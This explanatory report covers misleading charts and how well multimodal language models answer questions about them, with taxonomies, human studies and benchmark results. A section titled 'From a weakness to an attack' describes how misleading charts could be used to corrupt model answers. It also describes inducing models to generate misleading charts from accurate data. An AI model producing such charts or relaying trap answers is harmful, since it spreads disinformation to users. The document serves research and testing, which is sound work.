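# Misleading charts and multimodal language models: testing for the failure and correcting it at inference time

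## What makes a chart misleading, and how a model reads one

A misleading chart is one whose design or choice of data leads readers to a wrong conclusion about the underlying numbers. The problem is older than computer graphics, and Darrell Huff took examples from newspapers for *How to Lie with Statistics* in 1954. Such charts still do harm in public debate, and people now give them to software as well. A multimodal language model (MLLM or VLM in some papers) is a language model that takes images as well as text, so it can answer a question about a picture of a chart. When the chart is misleading, the model often gives the trap answer, which is the wrong answer that the distortion suggests.

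### The task and its scoring

In chart question answering, a model answers questions about the data behind a chart, given the chart's image. Masry, Do and colleagues (2022) built the usual benchmark, *ChartQA*, a fixed set of questions with known answers. They collected charts from Statista, the Pew Research Center, Our World in Data and the OECD, paid people to write 9,608 questions about them, and had a language model generate 23,111 more from written summaries. Some questions only require reading a value, such as the peak of the orange line. In a sample of 300 human-written questions, though, about three quarters needed arithmetic or logic, for instance to find the year in which two lines are furthest apart.

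ChartQA questions call for free-text answers. Tests built around misleading charts mostly use multiple choice, which allows the options to include the wrong answer the chart suggests, and a few questions ask for a ranking. In *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations*, Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) tested models on 143 questions about misleading charts: 115 multiple choice, 20 free text and 8 rankings. The chance of guessing correctly depends on the format. It is 1 in n for a multiple-choice question with n options and 1 in n! for a ranking of n items, or 1 in 24 for four items. For free text, it is conventionally taken to be zero. A test's random baseline is the accuracy expected from guessing on every question.

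Multiple-choice answers and rankings have to match exactly. For numbers, ChartQA accepts any answer within 5% of the true value, or |y − ŷ| / |y| ≤ 0.05, where y is the true number and ŷ is the model's. Masry and colleagues wanted to allow for small errors when software estimates values from an image. The rule is still in use, and *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026) gives practically the same formula. But the margin is too loose for years. As *EvoChart* (2024) points out, 1995 and 2008 lie within 5% of each other. EvoChart therefore allows no tolerance for values printed on the chart and keeps the 5% for values that have to be estimated. *ChartQAPro* (2025) keeps the margin for numbers in general but requires an exact match for years.

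### From image to tokens

A language model works on tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words, each converted into a vector (a list of numbers). An image must also be converted into vectors. The first stage is commonly a vision transformer, whose steps Masry and colleagues describe. It cuts the image into a grid of small patches, flattens each patch into a row of pixel values, and multiplies that row by a learned matrix to get a vector. It adds information about the patch's position in the image. Several layers then update each patch's vector using information from the others. In a multimodal language model, the resulting vectors enter the language model alongside the tokens of the question.

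A 448-by-448-pixel image cut into 16-by-16-pixel squares gives 784 patches. A tall bar covers dozens of them, while the label "15,000" at the foot of the axis may cover only two.

The model receives an image of the chart without the data table used to draw it. Masry and colleagues note that the table is not accessible in most real uses. To give the value of an unlabelled bar, the model has to locate the top of the bar, find the tick labels above and below it, and estimate where the top falls between them. Having the original table helps considerably. The best system in the ChartQA paper, which also used the image, answered 61.8% of the test questions with the original table and 45.5% with a table that software had extracted from the image. These figures are from 2022 and are long out of date as a measure of ability.

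### The main misleaders

A misleader is a design or selection choice that makes a chart misleading. In *Misinformed by Visualization*, Lo, Gupta and colleagues (2022) reviewed 6,500 images from the web, found 1,143 flawed charts, and sorted the flaws into 74 types. Lan and Liu (2024) identified 76 types in *I Came Across a Junk*. Both lists include flaws that only confuse the reader, such as a missing title. This report focuses on those that give the reader a definite but wrong message, and eleven of them cover most cases.

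Several of these tricks involve the axes. A **truncated axis** starts above zero or skips a stretch in the middle, so that small differences look large. This is clearly a fault in bar charts, where a bar's length represents its value, but less clearly so in line charts, and Lo and colleagues list truncated line charts among the cases their coders could not agree on. An **inverted axis** runs against convention, for example with values increasing downwards, so that a rise looks like a fall. A **dual axis** plots two series on different scales in one chart, so the choice of scales determines which line is higher and where the lines cross. One real chart showed cancer screenings and abortions this way. **Uneven ticks** are equally spaced marks whose values are not equally spaced, such as the sequence 10, 20, 40, 45 given in *Is this chart lying to me?* (Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues, 2025).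 An **unsuitable axis range** is so wide that it flattens a real change or so narrow that it exaggerates a trivial one.

Other misleaders involve the sizes of shapes. **3D effects** enlarge whatever is nearer to the viewer, so the front slice of a tilted pie looks bigger than an equal slice at the back. **Area encoding** represents numbers by areas, which people judge poorly. According to Stevens' power law, a rule from the psychology of perception, apparent size grows roughly as the area to the power of 0.7, so a circle with twice the area looks only about 1.6 times as large. Some designers scale a bubble's radius instead of its area, which gives a doubled value four times the area. *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models* (Mahbub, Islam and colleagues, 2026) includes this fault in its tests. In **misrepresentation**, the printed labels contradict the sizes. For example, a bar labelled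 60 might be shorter than its neighbour labelled 40.

The remaining three concern what goes into the chart. **Odd item order** arranges the entries in a way that creates a false pattern. *Unmasking Deceptive Visuals* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2020 chart from Georgia's health department that showed COVID-19 cases in five counties. Its bars ran from the highest count to the lowest instead of by date, which suggested that cases were falling. **Cherry-picking** shows part of the data and invites a conclusion about all of it. **Missing normalisation** shows totals where the reader needs rates. For example, a map of case counts that aren't divided by population mostly shows where people live.

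How common each of these is depends on who collected the charts. Truncated axes are the most common in the count by Lo and colleagues. Among the 2,604 charts of Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues, misrepresentation is the most common at 32%, ahead of 3D effects (14%) and truncated axes (9%). Both teams relied largely on charts that somebody online had already singled out as bad, so neither count includes tricks that nobody noticed. Inverted axes are rare online. Lo and colleagues found 19, of which 11 were copies or variants of one notorious chart of gun deaths in Florida. But they are the largest group in the 143-question test above, with 26 questions, so an average score on that test weights the misleaders quite differently from how often they appear online.

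### A worked example

In 2020 Claire Lauer and Shaun O'Brien, who study how design tactics deceive human readers, drew two bar charts of the same home sales: 15,509 in 2015 and 16,303 in 2016. On the first chart the axis starts at zero, so the second bar is 5.1% taller than the first, which matches the increase of 794 homes. On the other chart the axis is truncated to start at 15,000. The visible bars represent 509 and 1,303, so the second is 2.56 times as tall as the first. The accompanying question is how much sales increased, on a scale from 1 ("a little") to 6 ("a lot"). A reader who gives the truncated chart a higher rating has been misled, since the data are the same.

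Edward Tufte, a statistician who wrote on graphic design, proposed a number for this kind of exaggeration in the 1980s, the lie factor:

lie factor = relative change in the drawing ÷ relative change in the data

The change is 794 / 509, or 156%, in the drawing and 794 / 15,509, or 5.12%, in the data. The lie factor, the ratio of the two, is about 30; a faithful chart has a lie factor of 1. The 794 cancels out, leaving 15,509 / 509, so for two bars the exaggeration depends only on the first value and where the axis begins. If the axis began at 10,000, the lie factor would be 2.8.

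Lo and colleagues observe that the measure detects truncated axes and 3D pies but misses inverted axes, where the size of the change is right but its direction is wrong. It also flags some reasonable charts as misleading, such as those with a valid logarithmic scale.

The same example shows a weakness in the 5% rule. If the question asks for sales in 2016 and the model returns the figure for 2015, the error is 794 / 16,303, or 4.9%, and the answer counts as correct. Designers tend to truncate an axis when the values lie close together, and in those charts a 5% tolerance can accept the value of the wrong bar.

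Every number on the truncated home-sales chart is true, and a patient reader can recover both values from the axis. A chart of fabricated data, by contrast, can be drawn flawlessly, and only checking the source will expose it. Misleading charts also differ from adversarial images, in which an attacker makes pixel changes too small for a person to see, calculated to push a particular model towards an error. A misleader is visible, and it misleads people as well as models.

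### In the drawing or in the data

Whether a table can help depends on whether the misleader is in the chart's drawing or in its data. A simple way to test this is to list the plotted values in the order the chart shows them, then ask a careful reader the question without showing them the chart. If the reader is still drawn to the trap answer, the misleader is in the data; otherwise, it is in the drawing.

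One chart that Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues use plots the GDP per head of an invented country against uneven ticks, and asks whether it grew faster from 2000 to 2003 than from 2005 to 2008. The table settles the matter. GDP per head went from 10,000 to 25,000 dollars in the first period and from 31,000 to 38,000 in the second, so the answer is yes. For the main misleaders the test comes out like this:

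| Misleader | Does a correct table remove it? |
|---|---|
| Truncated axis, inverted axis, uneven ticks, unsuitable range | Yes: a table has no axis |
| 3D effects, area encoding | Yes: a table has no shapes |
| Misrepresentation | Yes, provided that the labels are right |
| Dual axis | Yes, provided that each series keeps its own scale |
| Odd item order | No, until someone sorts the rows |
| Cherry-picking | No: the missing rows stay missing |
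| Missing normalisation | No: the table lacks the population figures |

The three at the bottom differ in how far the problem can be corrected from the chart alone. Georgia's chart contained the dates, so sorting by date would have fixed it. A cherry-picked chart leaves out data that can't be recovered from the image, so the right answer is often that the chart does not settle the question.

A rule-based checker written by Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues provides some independent support for the distinction. It covers six faults that involve axes: truncation, inversion, dual axes, uneven ticks, odd item order and uneven bins (age groups of different widths, for example). They note that only the last two could also be detected from the data table alone, as one would expect if the table omits the evidence of the other four. The published taxonomies match the distinction less closely. Chen and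 colleagues' "manipulated data" group contains all three of the faults above that remain in a table, but it also includes overplotting, in which marks cover one another, and a complete table would list every hidden point. They put inappropriate aggregation, which pools the data in a way that invites a wrong conclusion, in their annotation group, although the pooled figures would appear unchanged in a table. It is therefore safer to check whether the fault in a particular chart would remain in its table than to rely on the name of the category.

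The test needs care with misrepresentation, where a chart's bars and labels don't match. A table copied from the labels is correct if only the bars are wrong, but it repeats the mistake if the designer drew the bars properly and mistyped a label.

A dual axis is a harder case. Often the data are sound and the designer had a real difficulty, because, as Lo and colleagues explain, when two series of very different size share one axis, the smaller one looks almost flat. In a correct table each series has its own column, and anyone can see whether there were more abortions than cancer screenings. By the test, this misleader is therefore in the drawing. But the table can only be correct if each line is matched to its scale, and a dual axis makes that difficult. Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues show a chart in which one of two invented series stays at 2,500 for five years. From a dual-axis version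 of it, the model InternVL2.5-8B extracted a series that climbs from 3,400 to 3,700 and then drops to 2,450. A text-only model that received this table could not check it against the chart's axes.

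## How misleading charts carry disinformation

Disinformation is false information spread on purpose, and a misleading chart can carry it without containing any false numbers, because readers draw the false conclusion themselves. Winnifred Wijnker, a science communication researcher, explains in Leiden University's *Misleading bar and pie charts* (2022) that people can take in a graph at a glance, so they often don't look at it properly. They see one bar much taller than another and conclude that something has risen sharply. If anyone objects, the person who drew the chart can point to the accurate axis labels.

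Someone who asks a multimodal language model about a chart may read only the answer and never look at the axis. This protects them from a misleading chart if the model reads it correctly, but makes them more likely to be misled if it doesn't.

### What people take from a distorted chart

Pandey, Rall and colleagues (2015), in *How Deceptive are Deceptive Visualizations?*, tested four distortions on human readers: a truncated axis, numbers shown as areas, a distorted aspect ratio and an inverted axis. They asked "how much" questions to test whether a chart exaggerated or understated a true message, and "what" questions to test whether it reversed the message. Ezera (2016), summarising the study, gives 330 participants and reports major misinterpretations, with rather large effects. A commentary with the same title as the paper adds that the distorted aspect ratio had the largest effect. Its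 author finds this plausible because a reader can imagine the missing part of a truncated bar more easily than a line chart with different proportions.

In *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers*, Yang, Restrepo and Stanley (2019) found that 83.5% of participants across five studies judged the same difference to be larger when a bar chart's axis was truncated. Expertise gave little protection, as PhD students in quantitative fields and in the humanities both showed the effect. The quantitative students were slightly more resistant, but only when nobody had warned them about truncation.

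Yang and colleagues (2021) report in the journal version that a thorough explanation of the trick, given right before people rated the graphs, reduced their overestimation of the differences but did not eliminate it. Those conditions are close to ideal for a warning, while a reader scrolling through a news feed usually gets no warning.

Changing the chart itself has had mixed results. In crowd-sourced experiments, *Truncating the Y-Axis* (2020) tested designs that alert viewers to the truncation, but the exaggeration persisted across designs. Ritchie, Wigdor and Chevalier (2019), in *A Lie Reveals the Truth*, reduced the exaggeration by following the truncated view with the standard one. The Leiden research also suggests that people who have fallen for a chart don't necessarily stay misled.

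Researchers disagree about how much harm truncation does. Long and Kay (2024) found that it did not affect how people judged the difference between two bars. The two home-sales charts suggest that the harm depends on what readers are trying to judge. They can measure the gap between the bars on either chart, and more easily on the truncated one because its scale is magnified. But the truncated chart misleads anyone who judges the increase by the ratio of the bars' heights. Truncation is therefore less likely to mislead a reader who asks "How many more homes?" than one who asks "Did sales rise a lot?", and public arguments are mostly about questions of the second kind.

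### Honest charts, false arguments

Experiments with distorted charts leave out a common way of misleading people, which is arguing badly from a sound chart. Lisnic, Polychronis and colleagues (2023), in *Misleading Beyond Visual Tricks*, looked for such arguments on Twitter. They collected 2.2 billion posts about COVID-19 from May 2020 to September 2021, used software to find likely charts in a random sample, and checked the results by hand, which left 9,958 posts. Unlike collections of notorious bad charts, this sample did not depend on anyone having called a chart misleading.

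Lisnic and colleagues first tried rating how deceptive each chart was, but they gave up because the four annotators who rated 400 posts rarely agreed (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.243, where 1 is perfect agreement). They turned instead to what the posters had written, and counted a post as misleading if it used the chart to support an opinion and the argument contained a reasoning error.

| What the post argues | Posts | With a reasoning error | With a design fault |
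|---|---|---|---|
| Against public health measures | 954 | 94.8% | 13.5% |
| For alternative treatments | 68 | 97.1% | 10.3% |
| For public health measures | 517 | 62.1% | 10.4% |
| Nothing (neutral) | 8,419 | not applicable | 12.4% |

Design faults such as truncated or dual axes were about as common in neutral posts as in posts with an agenda. Over half of the charts in opinion posts were screenshots from reputable sources, which made the argument seem impartial. Only 10 posts in the sample contained a misreading of the chart.

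One of the ten shows that a distorted drawing can still fool people. A chart of COVID-19 cases in Kansas plotted counties that required masks on an axis from 15 to 25 cases per 100,000 people, and counties that didn't on an axis from 4 to 14. The line for the mask counties looked lower although their numbers were higher, and the person who posted the chart cited it as evidence for masks.

Far more often, the problem was the choice of data or how it was interpreted. One social media user compared US COVID-19 cases from early July to mid-August in 2020 and 2021, before and after vaccines became available. Cases were higher in August 2021, so the user suggested that vaccination had failed. The chosen weeks left out the sharp fall in cases during the spring of 2021. Another user marked the start of vaccination in Uruguay on a chart of rising cases and implied that vaccination had caused the rise,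 with no evidence beyond the timing.

A third kind of error is ignoring the sizes of the groups being compared. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a chart of an outbreak in Barnstable County, Massachusetts, in which most of the cases were among vaccinated people. One person posting about it called the vaccinated "super-spreaders". But when most people are vaccinated, they can account for most of the cases even if the vaccine works. Suppose that 9,000 of a hypothetical town's 10,000 residents have had a vaccine that halves the risk of infection from 10% to 5%. The town will have 450 cases among the vaccinated and 100 among everyone else, so 82% of the cases will be vaccinated people. The text of the CDC's report cautioned against drawing conclusions about the vaccine from its data, but people shared the chart without that text.

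Lisnic and colleagues call such charts vulnerable. The charts are accurate, and nobody drew them to deceive, but they omit the context that would prevent the false conclusion. Most of them fail the test of comparing a chart with a table, because the same data would mislead in either form. For example, readers could make the same mistake with a table of the Barnstable cases.

The sample has limits. One author coded all 9,958 posts, after refining the categories with a colleague on a smaller set. The posts show what their writers argued, but not what the audience believed or whether the writers were lying or mistaken. As the paper notes, people who write about a chart have spent longer on it than people who glance at it, and a reader who misjudges a truncated bar and scrolls on doesn't appear in the sample. So the low count of misread charts doesn't contradict the laboratory results, which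 measure the impression a chart makes on a reader.

### Whether models notice a misleading caption

*When Visuals Aren't the Problem* (Lalai, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can spot both kinds of deception. Its dataset contains 3,015 chart-caption pairs in four groups: 793 with only a misleading caption, 1,110 with only a misleading design, 501 with both and 611 with neither. Many pairs came from the Twitter sample just described and others from Reddit. The researchers wrote the misleading captions for the group with both faults. Each model received descriptions of seven reasoning errors in one task and seven design errors in another, and had to name any that applied.

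Lalai and colleagues scored the answers mainly by F1, which combines the share of a model's error reports that are correct with the share of real errors that it finds, and has a maximum of 1. The last column below gives the share of pairs without errors for which the model reported none.

| Model | Only the caption misleads (F1) | Only the design misleads (F1) | Faultless pairs cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
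| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.50 | 0.69 | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.54 | 0.67 | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 30% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.49 | 0.58 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.22 | 0.28 | 73% |

Every model did worse on misleading captions than on badly designed charts, but part of the gap may come from where the examples were found. The pairs with only a misleading caption are all COVID-19 posts, while many of the badly designed charts come from a Reddit forum for ugly charts and may have unusually obvious faults.

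The scores for individual errors are more informative. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 0.71 on unsupported causal claims, which are often recognizable from their wording. No model scored above 0.18 on failures to account for statistical nuance, such as the Barnstable mistake. Detecting these requires the model to supply a number that appears in neither the chart nor the caption.

The right-hand column gives reason to discount even the better scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro found fault with 91% of the faultless pairs, so its reporting an error is little evidence that there is one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly passed far more of them, but it also missed many real errors. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the prompt told them which errors to look for, and someone who simply asks for a summary of a post gives no such hint.

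### The Florida gun-deaths chart

One example is the notorious chart of gun deaths in Florida, which has an inverted vertical axis. Tonglet and colleagues include it in their test set with a question about the general trend from 2003 to 2007. Two of the three possible answers describe opposite trends, and the third is that the trend can't be determined from the chart.

A hurried reader assumes that higher on the page means more, so on an inverted axis, a fall in deaths followed by a rise looks like a rise followed by a fall. Pandey and colleagues studied this reversal, and their inverted-axis test is a better guide to what readers take from the chart than the chart's fame is. Many copies probably circulate online as a warning about bad design, so their number is a poor guide to how many people the chart fooled.

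If someone pastes the chart into a chat and asks what happened to gun deaths, the model may misread it, as models have misread other charts. In an example from *The Perils of Chart Deception* (Mahbub and Islam, 2025), an inverted axis led GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to report a decreasing trend that wasn't there. More recent models also have trouble noticing inverted axes. In tests by Lalai and colleagues, the best F1 score for inverted axes was 0.49, and GPT-5 scored 0.15.

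If the model misreads the Florida chart, it writes that gun deaths rose and then fell, which is false even though the chart's numbers were true. The sentence has no axis, so the user has to return to the image to check it. Lisnic and colleagues speculate that badly designed charts are rare in misinformation partly because they still contain the correct values, which other people can use to expose the trick. Anyone who copies only the model's sentence into an article or a post removes that safeguard.

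### From a weakness to an attack

Experiments have shown that misleading charts deceive both people and models. Tonglet and colleagues argue that malicious actors could exploit this weakness in models, whose wrong answers would then spread disinformation and strengthen people's belief in it. They present this as a possibility, and the evidence they offer concerns human readers. For example, they cite a 2025 study by Tartaglione and de Wit for the claim that misleading charts can shift opinion even on a subject as polarised as Brexit.

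The attack works only if someone gets a misleading chart in front of a model, the model gives the wrong answer the chart suggests, and a user believes that answer. The experiments on models test the second step. Mahbub and colleagues say that the effect of misleading model answers on people still needs study, and Lalai and colleagues did not measure it either. Many documented charts support false arguments, as the Twitter sample shows, but those posts were addressed to people. Documenting an attack through a model would require evidence that someone published a chart in order to corrupt a model's answers.

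The difficulty of making misleading charts is unlikely to stop people from using them for disinformation. *ChartAttack* (Ortiz-Barajas, Tonglet and colleagues, 2026) showed that people can induce language models to produce misleading charts from accurate data, and that these charts make both human readers and other models less accurate.

It is less clear that an attacker would use a distorted axis. The posters on Twitter rarely needed one, because an official chart with a slanted caption was enough, and extracting the chart's data would not rebut the caption. But distorted axes may work better on models than on social media. A bad chart posted in public can attract dozens of people who point out the trick, while a user who asks a model about it in private sees only the model's answer.

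## Measuring how far accuracy falls

An accuracy test needs ordinary charts as well as misleading ones, because a low score on misleading charts proves little by itself. A model that reads every chart badly will read those badly too. The test should measure the drop in accuracy from ordinary charts to misleading ones.

### Running the test

Paired charts best isolate the effect of a misleading feature. The tester draws an ordinary and a misleading chart from the same table, changing only that feature, and asks the same question about both with the same answer options. Mahbub and colleagues built 800 such pairs. They point out that models also make mistakes on ordinary charts, so without a counterpart it is hard to tell whether the misleading feature caused a wrong answer or the question was difficult.

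Each question should go to the model in a new conversation, since earlier questions may give hints. The prompt should not mention that a chart may mislead, since most people who ask about a chart don't suspect it. Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, also varied the order of the options and put each question to each model 120 times, so that a tendency to choose the first option, for example, could not distort the result. Tonglet and colleagues used a simpler set-up, in which they told the models to give only the final answer and set the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most probable output at each step.

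The random baseline averages the chance of a correct guess over all the questions. For the 143 questions about misleading charts that Tonglet and colleagues used, taking multiple choice, free text and rankings in turn, it is:

(115 × 31.3% + 20 × 0% + 8 × 0.1%) ÷ 143 = 25.2%

The reported figure for the whole set is 25.6%, a difference too small to matter. A model can score below the baseline, and one that always gave the trap answer would score 0%. A score of 25% could therefore come from guessing, or from reading a quarter of the charts correctly and giving the trap answer on the rest.

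Scores also have a margin of error, because a different set of 143 questions would have given a somewhat different result. For a score p on n questions, the 95% margin is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). A score of 40% on 143 questions has a margin of 8 points either way, and halving that margin takes four times as many questions.

### Nineteen models from 2023 and 2024

Tonglet and colleagues tested 19 models from 2023 and 2024, so their main results describe older models. Eleven were general-purpose open-weight models, three were open models specialised in charts, and five were commercial: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

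Most of the questions came from tests designed for people. CALVI, which Lily Ge and colleagues published in 2023, has 45 questions on misleading charts and 15 on ordinary ones, all with invented data. CHARTOM has 56 questions, each with a misleading and an ordinary chart of the same invented data. VLAT, the standard test of how well people read ordinary charts, has 53 questions on 12 charts of real data. The researchers added 42 real misleading charts from the collection by Lo and colleagues and wrote a multiple-choice question for each. This gave 143 questions on misleading charts and 124 on ordinary ones. They also compared the results with published scores on the 2,500 test questions of ChartQA.

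On average, the models answered 26.4% of the questions about misleading charts correctly, compared with a random baseline of 25.6%. Their average was 23.8 points higher on ordinary charts, at about 50%, and 53.8 points higher on ChartQA than on misleading charts. The ChartQA comparison exaggerates the effect of misleaders, because the models scored about 30 points lower on the 124 ordinary charts than on ChartQA. More than half of the larger gap therefore has some other cause, such as different chart types or harder questions.

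People also do badly on misleading charts. The human scores below come from the original studies, as cited by Tonglet and colleagues. The last column divides the score on misleading charts by the score on ordinary ones.

| Test and readers | Ordinary charts | Misleading charts | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALVI, people | 80% | 39% | 49% |
| CALVI, 19 models | 52% | 24% | 46% |
| CHARTOM, people | 89% | 49% | 55% |
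| CHARTOM, 19 models | 48% | 22% | 46% |

People lost more points than the models because they started with higher accuracy, but both groups lost about half their accuracy. Individual scores vary widely, and Chen and colleagues cite a standard deviation of 16 points around the human average of 39%. Matching the average person on misleading charts is a low standard for a system that people will rely on.

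### Are the models really at chance?

Tonglet and colleagues summarize their finding as a drop in accuracy to the level of the random baseline. The drop holds up well under closer inspection, but the comparison with chance applies only to some of the models.

Differences in content between the two sets of questions can't explain the fall in accuracy. The 53 VLAT questions have no misleading versions and the 42 real misleading charts have no ordinary ones, but CHARTOM's charts are paired, and its average gap is 26 points, slightly more than on the full sets. The gap exceeds 20 points for 14 of the 19 models. The other five all scored below 40% on CHARTOM's ordinary charts, so their accuracy had little room to fall. GPT-4o had the widest gap, answering 36 of the 56 questions correctly on the ordinary charts and 13 on the misleading ones.

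The published percentages for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the 19 models overall, imply that it answered all 28 of CHARTOM's multiple-choice questions correctly from the ordinary charts but only 15 from the misleading ones. It evidently had the skills those questions required, so the change of chart must account for nearly all of the 13 errors.

The drop in accuracy also varied with question format. On the full sets, the average for multiple-choice questions fell from about 61% to 31%, while the average for free-text questions fell only from 14% to 12%. The free-text questions were the same 20 CHARTOM questions in both sets. The paper attributes some of the odd results here to hard free-text questions in VLAT, but it also describes VLAT as all multiple choice. Perhaps models choose a trap answer more readily when it is among the options. Most models also got almost no free-text answers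 right on either kind of chart, which left little room for a fall. A gap measured with multiple-choice questions may therefore not carry over to a system whose users type open questions.

The best models scored above chance on misleading charts, which the average across models doesn't show. Tonglet and colleagues estimated a confidence interval for each score by resampling the questions 5,000 times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 39.9%, with an interval from 31.5% to 48.3%, entirely above the chance baseline. The intervals for GPT-4o (36.4%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (34.3%) were also entirely above it. Two small models were below it, InternVL2.5-2B clearly and ChartGemma only just. The intervals for the remaining 14 models include the baseline, so the test can't rule out that they were guessing. It also can't rank the top models, since Claude answered only five more questions correctly than GPT-4o.

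Tonglet and colleagues also observe that the two models that did best on CALVI's misleading charts came second and third from last on ChartQA. They conclude that better ChartQA scores are unlikely to bring better accuracy on misleading charts. That may be right, but the same caution applies. CALVI has only 45 misleading charts and the average model scored 24% on them, so the order could be due to chance.

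Models also answered some questions correctly without using the chart. They did better on the 42 real misleading charts (34.7%) than on the invented data of CALVI and CHARTOM. Tonglet and colleagues suspected that the models remembered the events, and identified 22 questions that general knowledge could answer. GPT-4o answered 77% of these correctly with the chart and 50% without it. Tests that use real charts should therefore include a run without the images to see how much accuracy remains. Memory won't help with a chart of last month's figures, so a test on famous old charts makes a model look more reliable than it will be on new ones.

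### Models from 2025

Tonglet and colleagues later added three newer commercial models. In the text they name these as GPT-4.1, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but in the table they list GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The figures here are from the table.

| Model | Misleading charts | Ordinary charts | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 39.9% | 71.8% | 31.9 |
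| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.0% | 66.9% | 24.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 53.2% | 81.5% | 28.3 |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 89.5% | 33.6 |

GPT-5 answered 80 of the 143 questions about misleading charts correctly, which is far above chance and 23 more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gap between its accuracy on ordinary and misleading charts is still slightly wider than Claude's, because its accuracy on ordinary charts rose by about as much. The difference between the two models' gaps is well within the margin of error, so the safest reading is that a year of progress raised both scores without narrowing the gap. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the narrowest gap in the table, but it also has the lowest score on ordinary charts, and its score on misleading charts is hardly better than Claude's. Comparing systems requires both scores, because a model that reads ordinary charts poorly can also have a small gap.

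Ordinary charts have since become easy for the leading models. Seto and colleagues rebuilt VLAT with new charts and questions, so that the models could not answer from memory. Claude Opus 4.5 got 79.9% right, GPT-5.2 Pro 91.1% and Gemini 3 Flash 93.7%. The last two did better than the general public on 47 of the 53 questions. In 2024 a model's errors on a misleading chart could easily have come from a general weakness with charts, but that explanation is much less convincing for a model that gets over 90% of questions about ordinary charts right. For misleading charts, Seto and colleagues asked the models to name the misleaders rather than answer questions about the data, so they did not measure the corresponding accuracy.

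### Misleading ChartQA

A set of only 143 questions includes some misleaders just once or a few times. Chen and colleagues built a much larger test, *Misleading ChartQA*, by having a language model generate more questions from ones written by experts. Four visualisation experts listed 21 misleaders and matched them with 10 chart types, which gave 60 combinations, such as cherry-picking in a scatter plot. For each combination they prepared a seed question, drawing on earlier tests for people where possible and otherwise writing a new one. Each seed consisted of a chart, its data and drawing code, a multiple-choice question, the correct answer, the trap answer and an explanation of how the chart misleads.

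GPT-4o then varied the colours, layout, category names and numbers while keeping the misleader, and a program drew the new chart. A second GPT-4o component wrote a matching question, and a third checked whether the chart and question still had the intended misleader. If they did not, it sent back instructions for another attempt. The experts reviewed the output, and twenty doctoral students in data visualisation then checked the whole dataset and marked faulty items for removal. This left 3,026 questions.

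The dataset's 3,000 questions are variations on about 60 seeds. If a model misunderstands one seed, it will probably fail on many of the variants, so the questions carry less information than the same number of independent ones would. The test also has no versions of the charts without the misleaders, as Mahbub and colleagues object. It therefore measures how often a model is right about misleading charts, but not how much the misleaders reduce its accuracy.

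The public files also differ from the published description. Seto and colleagues counted 3,055 questions in them and found none on dual axes, so a high score on those files is no evidence that a model can handle dual axes. The files did include concealed uncertainty and missing data, but they left both out of their experiment because the charts did not look misleading without the accompanying questions.

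Chen and colleagues tested 16 models on a sample of 605 questions, where guessing would get 25.4% right. InternVL2.5-78B, an open model, scored highest at 47.95%, and GPT-4o scored 34.91%. In *Navigating the Mirage*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the official test set of 305 questions and also collected 110 misleading charts from earlier studies. The scores below are for models with no correction method.

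| Model | Misleading ChartQA, 305 questions | Collected charts, 110 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 45.57% | 35.45% |
| o4-mini | 55.08% | 69.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.21% | 62.73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.49% | 68.18% |

Accuracy has clearly improved since the first tests, when no model reached 50%, even allowing for the different samples of questions. But Gemini 3.1 Pro still gets three in ten questions wrong. The table gives little basis for choosing among the top three models, because Gemini 3.1 Pro leads Gemini 2.5 Flash by only ten questions out of 305, which is within the margin of error, and o4-mini moves from third place to first on the collected charts.

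Small differences in set-up can also matter as much as the choice of model. In a separate experiment on the same 305 questions, Zhang and colleagues report 52.13% accuracy for what appears to be the same unaided Qwen3-VL-8B. This is 6.6 points above its score in the table, and they do not explain the difference. Testers should therefore publish the exact prompt with the score.

Newer models may also have seen the questions. According to Seto and colleagues, the test set went online on 30 August 2025 and the full dataset on 8 March 2026. Both o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash came out before the test set, so their original training data can't have included the test files. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out after it, so its training data could have included them. Nobody has shown that it did, but new charts would test a new model more fairly.

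### The newest models

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a test of plain chart question answering on misleading charts with a model released since the middle of the year. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It tested 13 web agents, which are models that operate a browser on a user's behalf, on tasks that required using a chart. The agent opened a dashboard with the chart, went to a form, chose an action and submitted it. For example, it had to send the region with the largest value for priority review, rather than just name it.

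Most of the charts came from Misleading ChartQA and the earlier benchmark by Mahbub and Islam. Li and colleagues started with 508 misleading charts, kept those that could support a realistic task, and redrew each one without the misleader. This gave them 140 pairs of tasks, identical except for the chart. Each task offered one correct action, one that a misled reader would choose, and one that was irrelevant, so an agent choosing at random would be right about a third of the time.

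The average success rate was 77.4% with ordinary charts and 43.2% with misleading ones, a drop of 34.2 points. These are the results for the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models in the test, with their immediate predecessors:

| Model | Ordinary charts | Misleading charts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.6% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 51.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.1% | 45.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.0% | 54.3% |

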